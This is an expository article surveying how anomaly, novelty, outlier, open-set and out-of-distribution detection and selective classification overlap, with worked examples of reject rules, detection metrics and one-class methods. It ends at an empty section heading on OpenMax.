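# Novelty, open-set, out-of-distribution and anomaly detection: how one problem came to have many names, and what that cost

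## The shared problem: deciding when not to trust a classifier

Anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and selective classification are names for work on the same practical problem in machine learning. A trained system will meet inputs that its training examples prepared it for poorly, and by default it answers them anyway. Researchers under all these names look for ways to detect such inputs, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis model that classifies with high confidence even in difficult cases that it should flag for a human.

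The research communities that use these names have worked largely apart. Salehi and Mirzaei (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that researchers have investigated several of these topics independently although the concepts overlap. One result is that researchers sometimes use different words for the same thing and, more confusingly, the same word for different things. Sorting this out takes a few definitions, which are easiest to follow with a particular classifier in mind.

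### From an input to a score

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. To build one that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, developers train a neural network on labelled photographs, adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The classifier can then answer only "cat" or "dog", even when it is given a picture of an airplane. This design relies on the assumption that no classes exist besides those in the data, which the university textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed-set assumption.

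For each class the network produces a number, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A higher logit means that the network favours that class more strongly. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, one per class, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Suppose a picture gets a logit of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, the probability of "dog" is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88, and that of "cat" is 0.12. The classifier outputs "dog", the class with the highest probability. That probability, 0.88 here, is the maximum softmax probability, which some papers call the softmax response.

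The highest softmax probability can serve as a score, a number computed for each input to help decide whether to trust the classifier's answer. The decision also needs a threshold, and the system rejects any input that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.75, the system accepts the answer "dog" because its score is above the threshold. A second picture, with logits of 1.5 and 1, scores 0.62, so the system rejects it. Many other scores can be used with the same rule, some of which measure how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of the training examples.

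Calling a softmax score a "probability" overstates what it measures. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the known classes, leaving nothing for the possibility that the input belongs to none of them. The scores also depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7 and −9 give the first class 0.88, just as logits of 3 and 1 do. With two classes, the higher score cannot fall below 0.5, whatever the picture shows. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, the top class had an average probability of 91%, compared with 86% for real digits that the network misread.

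A threshold can still work with such inflated numbers if trustworthy answers tend to score higher than untrustworthy ones. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a score can rank answers well without being calibrated, and vice versa.

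### Two ways for inputs to change

The training data come from a distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. A distribution shift is a difference between this distribution and the distribution of the data the system receives in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. Covariate shift changes how inputs look, and so changes P(X), but doesn't change their correct labels. Semantic shift changes P(Y), typically because new classes appear, which also changes P(X).

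Say the training set is half cats and half dogs, all photographed in daylight. If 30% of the pictures that users later submit come from night-time, with cats and dogs still in equal numbers, that is covariate shift. If 10% of them show airplanes, the shares of cats, dogs and airplanes move from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and that is semantic shift. (Read literally, P(Y) would also change if dogs merely became more common than cats. In these fields "semantic shift" nearly always means classes absent from training.)

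A standard example of covariate shift, used in *Know When to Abstain* (2025), is a model trained on photographs of cats and tested on paintings of cats. Real datasets often mix covariate and semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) notes this mix in a common test in which a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, is given scenes from another dataset, Places. Authors also disagree about exactly how to separate the two. Valdenegro-Toro says that new classes can be a case of feature shift, his other name for covariate shift. The recent proposals reviewed in *Position* (2026) define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of labels given the input.

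The term "in-distribution" is also ambiguous. Some authors apply it to inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data, others to any input that belongs to one of the training classes. If a classifier is trained on daytime photographs of dogs and cats, a night photograph of a dog is in-distribution only in the second sense.

### Measuring how well a score sorts

Once someone has decided which test inputs the system should accept and which it should reject, the most common measure of how well a score separates them is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of acceptable inputs that pass against the share of unacceptable ones that pass. The area under it equals the chance that a random acceptable input scores higher than a random unacceptable one. If two acceptable pictures score 0.9 and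 0.7, and two unacceptable ones score 0.8 and 0.6, the acceptable picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 97% for separating the digit network's right answers from its wrong ones, even though the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%.

AUROC covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use, while the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate measures performance at just one. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats in-distribution inputs as the positives. The metric is the fraction of out-of-distribution inputs that pass the threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. With 200 in-distribution pictures of cats and dogs and 50 out-of-distribution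 pictures of airplanes, the threshold must admit 190 of the 200. If 15 airplanes also pass, the false positive rate is 15/50, or 30%.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using cropped pictures from another dataset, TinyImageNet, as the outsiders. The AUROC was 95.3%, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but the false positive rate was 34.7%, so the detector would have accepted more than a third of the outside pictures.

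Readers also have to check which group a paper treats as positive. Valdenegro-Toro treats out-of-distribution inputs as positive and gives them higher scores. Reversing both the labels and the score leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes the meaning of the false positive rate. Under Valdenegro-Toro's convention, it is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the out-of-distribution ones.

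Neither measure registers how often the classifier is right in the first place. Selective classification, in which a classifier may abstain, uses a pair of quantities that do:

coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers among accepted inputs / accepted inputs

A classifier that accepts 80 of 100 pictures and gets 4 of those 80 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. Raising the acceptance threshold might leave 50 accepted pictures with one error, for a coverage of 50% and a risk of 2%. The field studies this trade-off between coverage and risk.

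The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, condenses that trade into one number by averaging the selective risk over all thresholds. Lower is better. Imagine four pictures ranked from the highest score to the lowest, with answers that are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the top one, two, three and then all four gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, an average of about 0.15. (The formula in Jaeger and colleagues joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath, which gives 0.11 here. With thousands of pictures the difference is negligible.)

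AURC also rises with the classifier's error rate. If a classifier makes one error in four predictions and ranks it last by confidence, the average risk is 0.06. With two errors in four, both ranked last, it is 0.21. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 100% in both cases.

### Five pictures and a disagreement about what to reject

All of these measures presuppose that someone has decided which inputs ought to go. Here the fields part ways. Let the cat-dog classifier, trained on daylight photographs, receive five pictures, with scores invented for the purpose:

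- a clear photograph of a dog, which it labels "dog" with a score of 0.99;
- an ambiguous daylight photograph of a cat, which it labels "dog" with a score of 0.55;
- a dog at night, which it labels "dog" with a score of 0.80;
- a drawing of a dog, which it labels "cat" with a score of 0.70;
- an airplane, which it labels "dog" with a score of 0.95.

The airplane's high score is realistic. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) reports tests of sixteen methods on pictures from outside the training data and describes this failure. An input far from the decision boundary, the line that divides the classes, can look like a clear member of the class on its side, so the method fails to reject it. This does not always happen. When a network trained on digits was tested on pictures of clothing, eleven of the sixteen methods accepted fewer than 1% of those pictures, at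 a setting meant to accept 70% of inputs.

The table gives the verdict each field counts as correct for each picture. Standard tests often omit the night photograph and the drawing, and where they do, the entry follows from the field's definition of its task.

| Field | Clear dog (right) | Ambiguous cat (wrong) | Dog at night (right) | Dog drawing (wrong) | Airplane (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
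| Selective classification | accept | reject | accept | reject | outside the task |
| Open-set recognition | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Out-of-distribution detection, judged by class | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Out-of-distribution detection, judged by any change in the input | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection, with cats and dogs as normal | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |
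| Sensory anomaly detection, with daylight photographs as normal | accept | accept | reject | reject | outside the task |
| One-class classification, with dogs as the class | accept | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| Outlier detection within one collection | accept | reject if unusual there | reject if unusual there | reject if unusual there | reject if unusual there |
| Failure detection | accept | reject | accept | reject | reject |

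Open-set recognition and class-based out-of-distribution detection have identical rows. Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, say that the two task settings are the same and that the difference is in the data. In open-set recognition, experimenters usually split one dataset by class and hide some classes during training. In out-of-distribution detection, they train on one whole dataset and use others as the out-of-distribution data. Yang and colleagues agree, but add that open-set recognition discourages using extra data in training and that out-of-distribution detection covers a wider range of learning tasks. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) still uses the class-based definition, under which an input is out of distribution when its label falls outside the training classes.

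Semantic anomaly detection and novelty detection also produce the same verdicts. In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, though, these tasks only require the system to recognise that a picture shows neither a cat nor a dog, not to tell the two apart. The surprising entry in all these rows is the ambiguous cat. The classifier has called it a dog, but a detector that lets this wrong answer through is still correct, because the picture belongs to a known class.

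Out-of-distribution detection has the opposite problem, because one name covers several tasks. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) found conflicting conventions for inputs such as the night photograph and the drawing. Most studies leave such inputs out of the test, a few include them and accept them all, and a few others reject them all. Averly and Chao would reject the drawing, because the classifier gets it wrong, and accept the night photograph, because the classifier gets it right. They also call this out-of-distribution detection, although its verdicts match those in the failure-detection row.

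Yang and colleagues allow that rejecting every changed input can make sense for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a model should perhaps answer only under the conditions of its training. Valdenegro-Toro's definition is similarly broad, counting dogs of a breed missing from the training set as out of distribution. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* draws the border differently, assigning semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to out-of-distribution detection. This division is hard to reconcile with the view that the two fields share a task.

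The older-sounding terms are used no more consistently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) notes that some studies use anomaly, novelty, outlier and out-of-distribution interchangeably and others do not. It defines the terms relative to a collection of horses: a zebra is an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier, a horse of a new breed is a novelty, and a flower is out of distribution. By these definitions, the airplane would not be a novelty, and the table's entry for novelty detection would have to change.

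Agreement in a single cell can also be accidental. One-class classification learns the boundary of one class from examples of that class alone, so it rejects the ambiguous cat for not being a dog. Selective classification rejects the same cat because the classifier mislabelled it. If the classifier had labelled the cat correctly, selective classification would accept it and one-class classification would still reject it.

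Selective classification and failure detection both target the classifier's errors. They differ over inputs from unknown classes, which tests of selective classification usually leave out. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) uses a single "reject" decision both for inputs too noisy to classify and for inputs from outside the distribution.

The choice of row changes a detector's measured quality even when the detector stays the same. Under failure detection, the five invented scores have an AUROC of 83%, because only one of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the night dog and the airplane, is in the wrong order. If the goal is to reject pictures by class, the airplane is the only one to reject, but it outscores three of the other four, so the AUROC drops to 25%. If the goal is to reject every changed input, the AUROC is 50%. Under selective classification,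 with the airplane left out, it is 100%.

The five-picture example exaggerates the effect, but it also appears in real networks. Cen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and used TinyImageNet as the foreign data. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 75.6% when misclassified pictures from known classes were labelled "accept", and 84.9% when they were labelled "reject".

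Someone who reads and publishes within a single row of the table has little reason to look at the others, and so may miss results already found under another name. The identical rows make this likely enough to be worth checking, and comparing papers would test it. It is harder to tell whether the separation slowed work on safety, that is, on keeping automated systems from acting on answers they should have withheld. Nobody can observe how that work would have gone in a single field.

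## Before 2013: reject options, outliers, novelty and one-class learning

### Chow's rule and the price of a mistake

Classifiers that can decline to answer began with machines for reading printed characters. Worn type and electrical noise made some characters hard to tell apart. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, used statistical decision theory to ask when a machine should reject a character instead of naming it.

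Suppose that a misread character costs 10 cents to put right later, and that a clerk can read a rejected one for 2 cents. Let p be the probability of the most likely character, given what the machine has measured. An answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering costs 10 × (1 − p) cents on average. Rejecting costs 2 cents whatever the character was. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

10 × (1 − p) > 2, that is, when p < 0.8.

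At p = 0.95, an answer costs half a cent on average, so the machine should answer. At p = 0.7, an answer costs 3 cents and the clerk is the better choice. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so we can set the cost of an error to 1 and call the cost of a rejection c. The machine should then reject when p < 1 − c. With two classes, the higher probability is always at least 0.5, so the machine should never reject if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error.

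Chow's paper also covers the case where nobody can say how much worse an error is than a rejection, but the clerks can handle only so many rejections. The aim is then the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, and the same rule achieves it. If a system accepts a character with p = 0.6 and rejects another with p = 0.9, swapping the two decisions leaves the number of rejections unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.3. Such a swap is always possible unless the system rejects the characters with the lowest p first.

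In 1970 Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 makes the machine accept an extra 1% of all characters. Each of these has a p between 0.79 and 0.80, so about a fifth will be wrong, and the overall error rate rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps from a threshold of 1 downwards gives the error rate at any threshold, without anyone having to check the machine's answers.

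All this holds only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the system estimates the probabilities with errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the estimates run too high for the letter O, for instance, that letter needs a stricter threshold than the others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) still starts from the same cost model. Later papers on neural networks also use the same score, the highest class probability, which they compute as the maximum softmax probability.

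### Distance reject, for inputs from no known class

Chow's derivation makes the closed-set assumption. It enters through Bayes' rule, which turns what the system has learned about each class into a probability:

P(i | x) = f(x | i) P(i) / f(x)

Here P(i) is the share of inputs that belong to class i, and f(x | i) is the density of that class at x, roughly how often its members have measurements close to x. The denominator f(x), the mixture density, is the sum of f(x | j) P(j) over all known classes j. Dividing by f(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it also discards the only quantity that would show whether anything like x has been seen before.

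An invented example shows the loss. A machine tells two equally common characters apart by their width. The widths of each character are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the mean is 10 units for the first character and 14 for the second.

| Width | Mixture density f(x) | Probability of the second character | Chow's rule, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.20 | 0.9997 | accept |
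| 12 | 0.054 | 0.5 | reject |
| 20 | 0.000000003 | above 0.9999999 | accept |

A mark 20 units wide is almost certainly neither character. It lies six standard deviations from the nearer average but ten from the other, so the rule accepts it with more confidence than it would a perfect specimen of the second character. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the highest possible probability passes any threshold.

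In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson proposed testing the mixture density f(x) against a threshold as well. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit them with being the first to use a density threshold for this purpose. Dubuisson and Masson called the new decision "distance reject" to distinguish it from Chow's "ambiguity reject". With a density threshold of 0.001, the machine in the example rejects the mark of width 20 for distance and the one of width 12 for ambiguity. Le Capitaine and Frélicot add that distances from each class are often easier to work with here than class probabilities. An input can be far from every class, but its class probabilities must still add up to 1.

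Both kinds of rejection appear in a car diagnosis system that Dubuisson later worked on with the manufacturer PSA Peugeot Citroën. In *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) wanted to detect converters too worn to meet emission limits. They had training data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal limit, because ageing more on a test bench cost too much. They set the penalty for an ambiguity rejection at 0.3, so the system named a class only if its probability was above 0.7. If the density fell below 0.02, the system treated the converter as unknown.

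Plain distance reject could not separate half-worn converters, which are still legal, from ruined ones, which are not. Both are unlike the two converters in the training data, so the rule rejects both. Boatas and colleagues therefore marked out two regions of the measurement space by hand, one for converters between fresh and worn and another for those beyond the limit. They assumed that unknown converters were distributed uniformly within each region, with every point equally likely. They admitted that the real distribution was not uniform, and said that road and endurance tests were needed to find out whether the method was useful to a manufacturer.

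### Outliers in statistics and data mining

Statisticians had encountered strange data much earlier, without any classifier. They worried that a few bad measurements in a finished set would spoil whatever they computed from it. In *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) trace this work to an 1887 paper by Edgeworth. In *A survey of outlier detection methodologies*, Hodge and Austin (2004) adopt the statistician Grubbs's definition, that an outlier "appears to deviate markedly" from the other members of its sample. Whether a value is an outlier therefore depends on the sample, so a height of two metres stands out in a school class but not in a basketball team.

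Grubbs's test from 1969 measures the deviation in standard deviations:

Z = |x − mean| / standard deviation

The analyst flags x if Z exceeds a critical value, set so that clean data would rarely reach it. Hodge and Austin credit the test with having no parameters for the user to choose, but warn that the result depends on the number of records. If four readings are 10 and a fifth is 1,000, the mean is 208 and the standard deviation is about 443, so the fifth reading has a Z of 1.79. If the fifth reading is 11, its Z is still 1.79. The outlier inflates the standard deviation used to calculate its own Z, and with five readings no value can score higher than 1.79.

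Hodge and Austin describe two ways of dealing with such contamination. One is to remove the most suspicious points, fit the model again, and repeat until nothing stands out. The other is to keep all the data and use a robust method, whose results a few extreme values can't change much. Much of the work on novelty detection avoids the difficulty by assuming that the training data are clean, but people with a single messy dataset can't assume that.

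Data mining, the search for patterns in large databases, reversed the purpose of outlier detection. Banks and network operators wanted to find outliers because they pointed to stolen cards and intruders. Chandola and colleagues distinguish anomalies, which interest the analyst, from noise, which gets in the way.

They also describe anomalies that a score computed from a single value would miss. If a shopper usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 at Christmas, spending $1,000 in December is normal, but the same bill in July is a contextual anomaly. In a collective anomaly, each value is ordinary but the pattern is abnormal, as when an electrocardiogram stays too long at a low reading that it normally passes through.

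The methods in Hodge and Austin's survey differ mainly in the data available to the analyst. Without labels, the analyst can only look for the most remote points in the data. With labelled examples of both normal and abnormal cases, the analyst can train an ordinary classifier, but it may fail on new kinds of fraud. If only normal examples are available, the system has to learn what normal looks like and flag the rest. Hodge and Austin note that authors generally call this third approach novelty detection. It suits machinery such as aircraft engines especially well, because engineers don't want to damage an engine to collect examples of faults.

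### Novelty detection for networks in service

Engineers took up novelty detection in the early 1990s, when they began applying neural networks and other learned models to equipment that could fail in unforeseen ways. Smyth and Mellstrom's *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* (1992) describes a classifier for a NASA fault-diagnosis task that could reject inputs from classes absent from its training data. They wrote that a learned model must be able to detect when an input falls outside what it was trained on.

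A year later, Smyth's *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* attributed the problem to the type of model. Discriminative models, which learn only the probability of each class given the input, are built on the assumption that the list of classes is complete and have no built-in way to detect novelty. Dubuisson and Masson had found the same flaw in Chow's rule. Generative models learn the density of each class, which provides the information needed to detect novelty.

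Another use was in medicine, where Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, looked for epileptic seizures as departures from a model of normal signals. The model was a mixture of Gaussian densities, with components added during training. They used the same threshold to build the mixture and, after training, to declare an input novel, so that they didn't have to pick another by hand.

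The best-known account of novelty detection from these years is Bishop's. Bishop, at AEA Technology in Harwell, England, wrote *Neural network validation* (1993) in response to a complaint from industry that nobody could show that a trained network would remain reliable in routine use. The 1994 journal version, *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, tests the method on monitoring pipelines that carry oil, water and gas together. *Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) explains the appeal of neural networks for such tasks. Engineers often can't work out from physics what the instruments should read, but a network can learn the relation from enough labelled measurements. However, it will also produce an answer for a mixture or flow pattern that was not in the training data.

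Bishop's argument starts from how such a network learns. Training reduces the average squared error over the examples. Regions of the input space with many examples count heavily in that average and regions with few hardly count at all, so the network's output is well determined only where training inputs are dense. The density of the training inputs is therefore a guide to reliability. Bishop estimated it with Parzen windows, a method that places a small Gaussian bump on each of the n training inputs and averages the bumps:

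f(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

K is the height of the bump at a given distance from its centre. The value of f(x) is high when x is near many training inputs, because their bumps add up, and close to zero when x is far from all of them.

To turn this into a decision, Bishop treated "known" and "novel" as two classes and applied Bayes' rule. That requires a density for novel inputs, of which there are by definition no examples. Bishop assumed it to be constant over some large region. If its value there is k, and a share q of all inputs is novel, an input is more likely novel than known when

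q × k > (1 − q) × f(x), that is, when f(x) < k × q / (1 − q).

In the example of the two characters, suppose a tenth of all marks are novel and their widths are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, which makes k = 0.01. The threshold is then 0.01 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.0011. The density at width 20 is far below this, so the test rejects that mark. The mark of width 12 has a density of 0.054 and passes easily, although the classifier can only guess which character it is. Neither Chow's rule nor a density test can replace the other.

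This has the same form as the distance reject that Dubuisson and Masson proposed at almost the same time. Bishop's derivation shows that both versions assume novel inputs are spread evenly. Thresholding the density is the best policy if they are, and can be a poor one if they aren't. The method is worst at detecting a new class that resembles the known ones. Suppose the novel marks are all copies of a third character, with an average width of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A mark of width 12 is then more likely to be novel than known, by about 0.080 to 0.049, but the density test still accepts it.

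Whether widths are "evenly spread" also depends on the units, and no choice of units is neutral. If widths are uniformly distributed, their logarithms are not, and the engineer who switches to logarithms can change which inputs the test rejects.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, still describe the low-density test as the standard approach. Their alternative uses a second, unlabelled sample that may contain novelties. They train a classifier to separate the normal examples from this mixed sample, which lets them learn where novelties fall instead of assuming it. They can learn this only if the unlabelled sample already contains some novelties.

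### Learning the boundary of one class

Density estimates need a lot of data when each input consists of many measurements. Dividing each measurement into ten intervals gives a thousand cells for three measurements and a trillion for twelve, nearly all of them empty. But a detector only needs a boundary around the region where normal data lie, not the density everywhere. Finding that boundary is called one-class classification, a name that Moya, Koch and Hostetler used in 1993 for networks that recognised targets.

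The most widely used of them adapts the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000), in *Support vector method for novelty detection*, had one class only, so they separated it from the origin of the coordinate system. In the original measurements this would rarely make sense, because the origin is just the point where all the readings are zero. They first map each input x to a point Φ(x) in a space with many more dimensions, where the inner product of two points equals a measure of similarity called a kernel. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

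k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s)

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by s. After this mapping every input lies at a distance of 1 from the origin, and similar inputs lie in similar directions. A flat surface can then cut off the part of the space that holds the normal data, and in the original measurements that surface becomes a curved boundary around them. The method finds it by solving

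minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to w · Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training example i.

The vector w sets the direction of the surface and ρ its offset. The first two terms together push the surface away from the origin, which tightens the boundary around the data. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls on the wrong side, and the last term penalizes it. The user chooses ν, between 0 and 1, which is the maximum share of training examples that can fall outside the boundary. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, the boundary excludes at most 50.

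To judge a new input, the method adds up its similarities to the training examples, each with a weight αᵢ, and accepts it if the total reaches ρ:

α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x) ≥ ρ

The weights add up to 1, and examples well inside the boundary have a weight of zero. If the user sets ν to 1, all the weights become equal, and with the Gaussian kernel the sum is Bishop's Parzen estimate up to a constant factor. In this sense, the one-class machine is a density threshold that keeps only the examples needed to define the boundary.

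At Delft, Tax and Duin arrived at a different picture, which they named support vector data description and set out in papers of 1999 and 2004. They draw the smallest sphere that holds most of the data. With centre a, radius R and a charge C for each unit of slack, the problem is to

minimise R² + C × (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

A larger C increases the penalty for leaving examples outside, so the sphere grows. The method rejects a new input if it lies farther than R from the centre. With the Gaussian kernel, the squared distance from the centre equals a constant minus twice the same weighted sum of similarities. A shorter distance therefore means a higher sum, and if C = 1/(νn), the sphere and the flat surface accept and reject the same inputs. The two can differ with kernels for which k(x, x) varies between inputs.

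How well either method works depends on where novelties lie. The user can set the share of normal examples to reject, but can't measure how many novel examples are accepted without having some to test. A tight boundary is a sensible choice when novelties might appear anywhere, but it offers little protection against those that fall inside it.

### What reviewers made of the names

The one-class support vector machine shows how loosely researchers used the names. Its inventors presented it as novelty detection in 2000. The journal version, *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, 2001), took its title from statistics, where the support of a distribution is the region in which its values can fall. Smyth's 1993 paper also uses two names, with "anomaly detection" in the title and "novelty detection" in the first sentence of the abstract.

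Reviewers noticed early that one problem had several names. Markou and Singh's two-part survey of novelty detection, published in 2003, sorted the field by technique, with one part on statistical methods and the other on neural networks. A year later, Hodge and Austin wrote that many outlier methods were "fundamentally identical but with different names chosen by the authors". They listed outlier, novelty, anomaly, noise and deviation detection, along with exception mining. They chose "outlier detection" for their own survey but used "novelty detection" where it seemed to fit. Chandola and colleagues describe that survey as one of anomaly detection. Their own list of words for the things detected includes "discordant observations", "peculiarities" and "contaminants".

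Chandola and colleagues tried to distinguish novelties from anomalies by what happens after detection. A novel pattern, such as a new topic in an online discussion group, typically becomes part of what the system counts as normal, whereas a fraudulent payment does not. They conceded that researchers often use methods for one task on the other. Pimentel and colleagues, in a 2014 review of novelty detection, treated the task as one-class classification and attributed the variety of terms to the different applications they came from.

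Some of the separation was justified. Chandola and colleagues pointed out that a small fluctuation can be alarming in a patient's temperature but meaningless in a share price, so applying a method from one domain in another isn't straightforward. They said most techniques solve a specific version of the problem, shaped by the kind of data and labels available in an application. But they also thought too many methods stayed in the domains where they were invented, and hoped their survey would help researchers use them elsewhere.

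Neither list of synonyms includes reject options, even though distance reject and Bishop's novelty detector apply the same test. Still, Boatas and colleagues cite two of Smyth's papers on fault detection, one of which has "novel fault conditions" in its title. Both groups were monitoring machines, and this shared application seems to have connected them more than a shared method did.

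## 2013 to 2020: open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection form as separate fields

Open-set recognition grew out of tests of face recognition. Suppose a door camera compares each visitor with a gallery of enrolled employees. If the system always returned the closest match, it would admit every stranger under some employee's name, so it should accept a match only if the score reaches a threshold. Out-of-distribution detection took shape in 2016, among researchers who worried about accidents with neural networks. The two fields came to study nearly the same task with different mathematics and tests.

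### Openness and open space

In 2013, *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, formally defined the problem. Earlier papers on open-set face recognition had dealt only with how to run the tests. The definition divides classes into known ones, which supply training examples, and unknown ones, which appear only in testing. A system must recognise the known classes of interest and reject everything else.

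A quantity called openness measures how far a test departs from the closed-set assumption:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the system must identify. If the numbers of training, testing and target classes are equal, openness is 0. If a cat-dog classifier is also tested on airplanes, there are two training classes, three testing classes and two target classes, so openness is 1 − √(4/5), or 11%. With 98 unknown classes instead of one, openness is 80%. The formula only counts classes, so wolves would give the same 11% as airplanes, although a classifier will confuse wolves with dogs far more easily.

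Openness describes a test, and Scheirer and colleagues also wanted a quantity that describes a classifier. They were dissatisfied with the support vector machine, which in its linear form separates dogs from the other known classes with a flat surface. Everything on one side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. They called the region far from known data "open space", and defined open space risk as the share of the accepted region that lies there:

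R(f) = [∫ f(x) dx over O] / [∫ f(x) dx over S]

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts x as a dog and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball containing all the dogs in the training data, and O is the open space inside S. Suppose S has radius R and the training data fill a smaller ball of radius r at its centre. If each picture consists of d measurements, a flat surface through the centre gives a risk of 1 − (r/R)^d. With two measurements and R ten times r, the risk is 0.99. One picture description in the experiments had 3,780 measurements, which makes the risk practically 1 even if R is only 1% larger than r.

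Measuring risk by volume treats all parts of open space alike. Scheirer and colleagues justified this with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favour one. This is close to Bishop's assumption that novelties are evenly spread, and both are weak because unknown classes may cluster near the known ones.

The learning task is then to find the classifier that minimises

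R(f) + λ × E(f)

where E(f) measures the errors on the training data and λ sets their weight. Without R(f) this is ordinary training. Without E(f), a classifier could do well by accepting almost nothing.

Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat surface parallel to the first, on the far side of the dogs. It accepts only the slab between the two surfaces, and moves both in or out to balance the two kinds of risk. Scheirer and colleagues defended the slab by pointing out that its share of the ball's volume falls to zero as the ball grows. But their formula divides by the accepted region's volume, not the whole ball's. A slab extends sideways without limit, so almost all of it lies far from the data, and its risk under the formula approaches 1 too. They called the formula only one theoretical possibility, and for the actual optimisation they used a different penalty based on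 the slab's thickness.

The slab helped in the experiments. The known classes came from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and the unknown objects from ImageNet. At an openness of 82%, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than an ordinary linear support vector machine. In a face test with 12 enrolled people, the two methods did about equally well when only those people appeared, but the 1-vs-set machine did better when the test also included strangers, up to 82 of them.

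According to Yang and colleagues, researchers in the field were reluctant to use extra training data because they wanted a guaranteed bound on open space risk. Such a bound has to hold even for classes that nobody thought to collect. Training on a thousand pictures of airplanes can teach a classifier to reject airplanes, but it doesn't limit what the classifier accepts elsewhere in open space. It also makes airplanes a known class, so a test with airplanes no longer measures how the system handles the unknown.

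The definition allows extra data. It uses examples of other known classes as negatives and sets no limit on their number. The reluctance to use extra data is therefore more a research custom than a mathematical requirement. It still separated the field from later work on out-of-distribution detection, where outlier exposure (training on collected outside examples) became common.

### OpenMax, step by step

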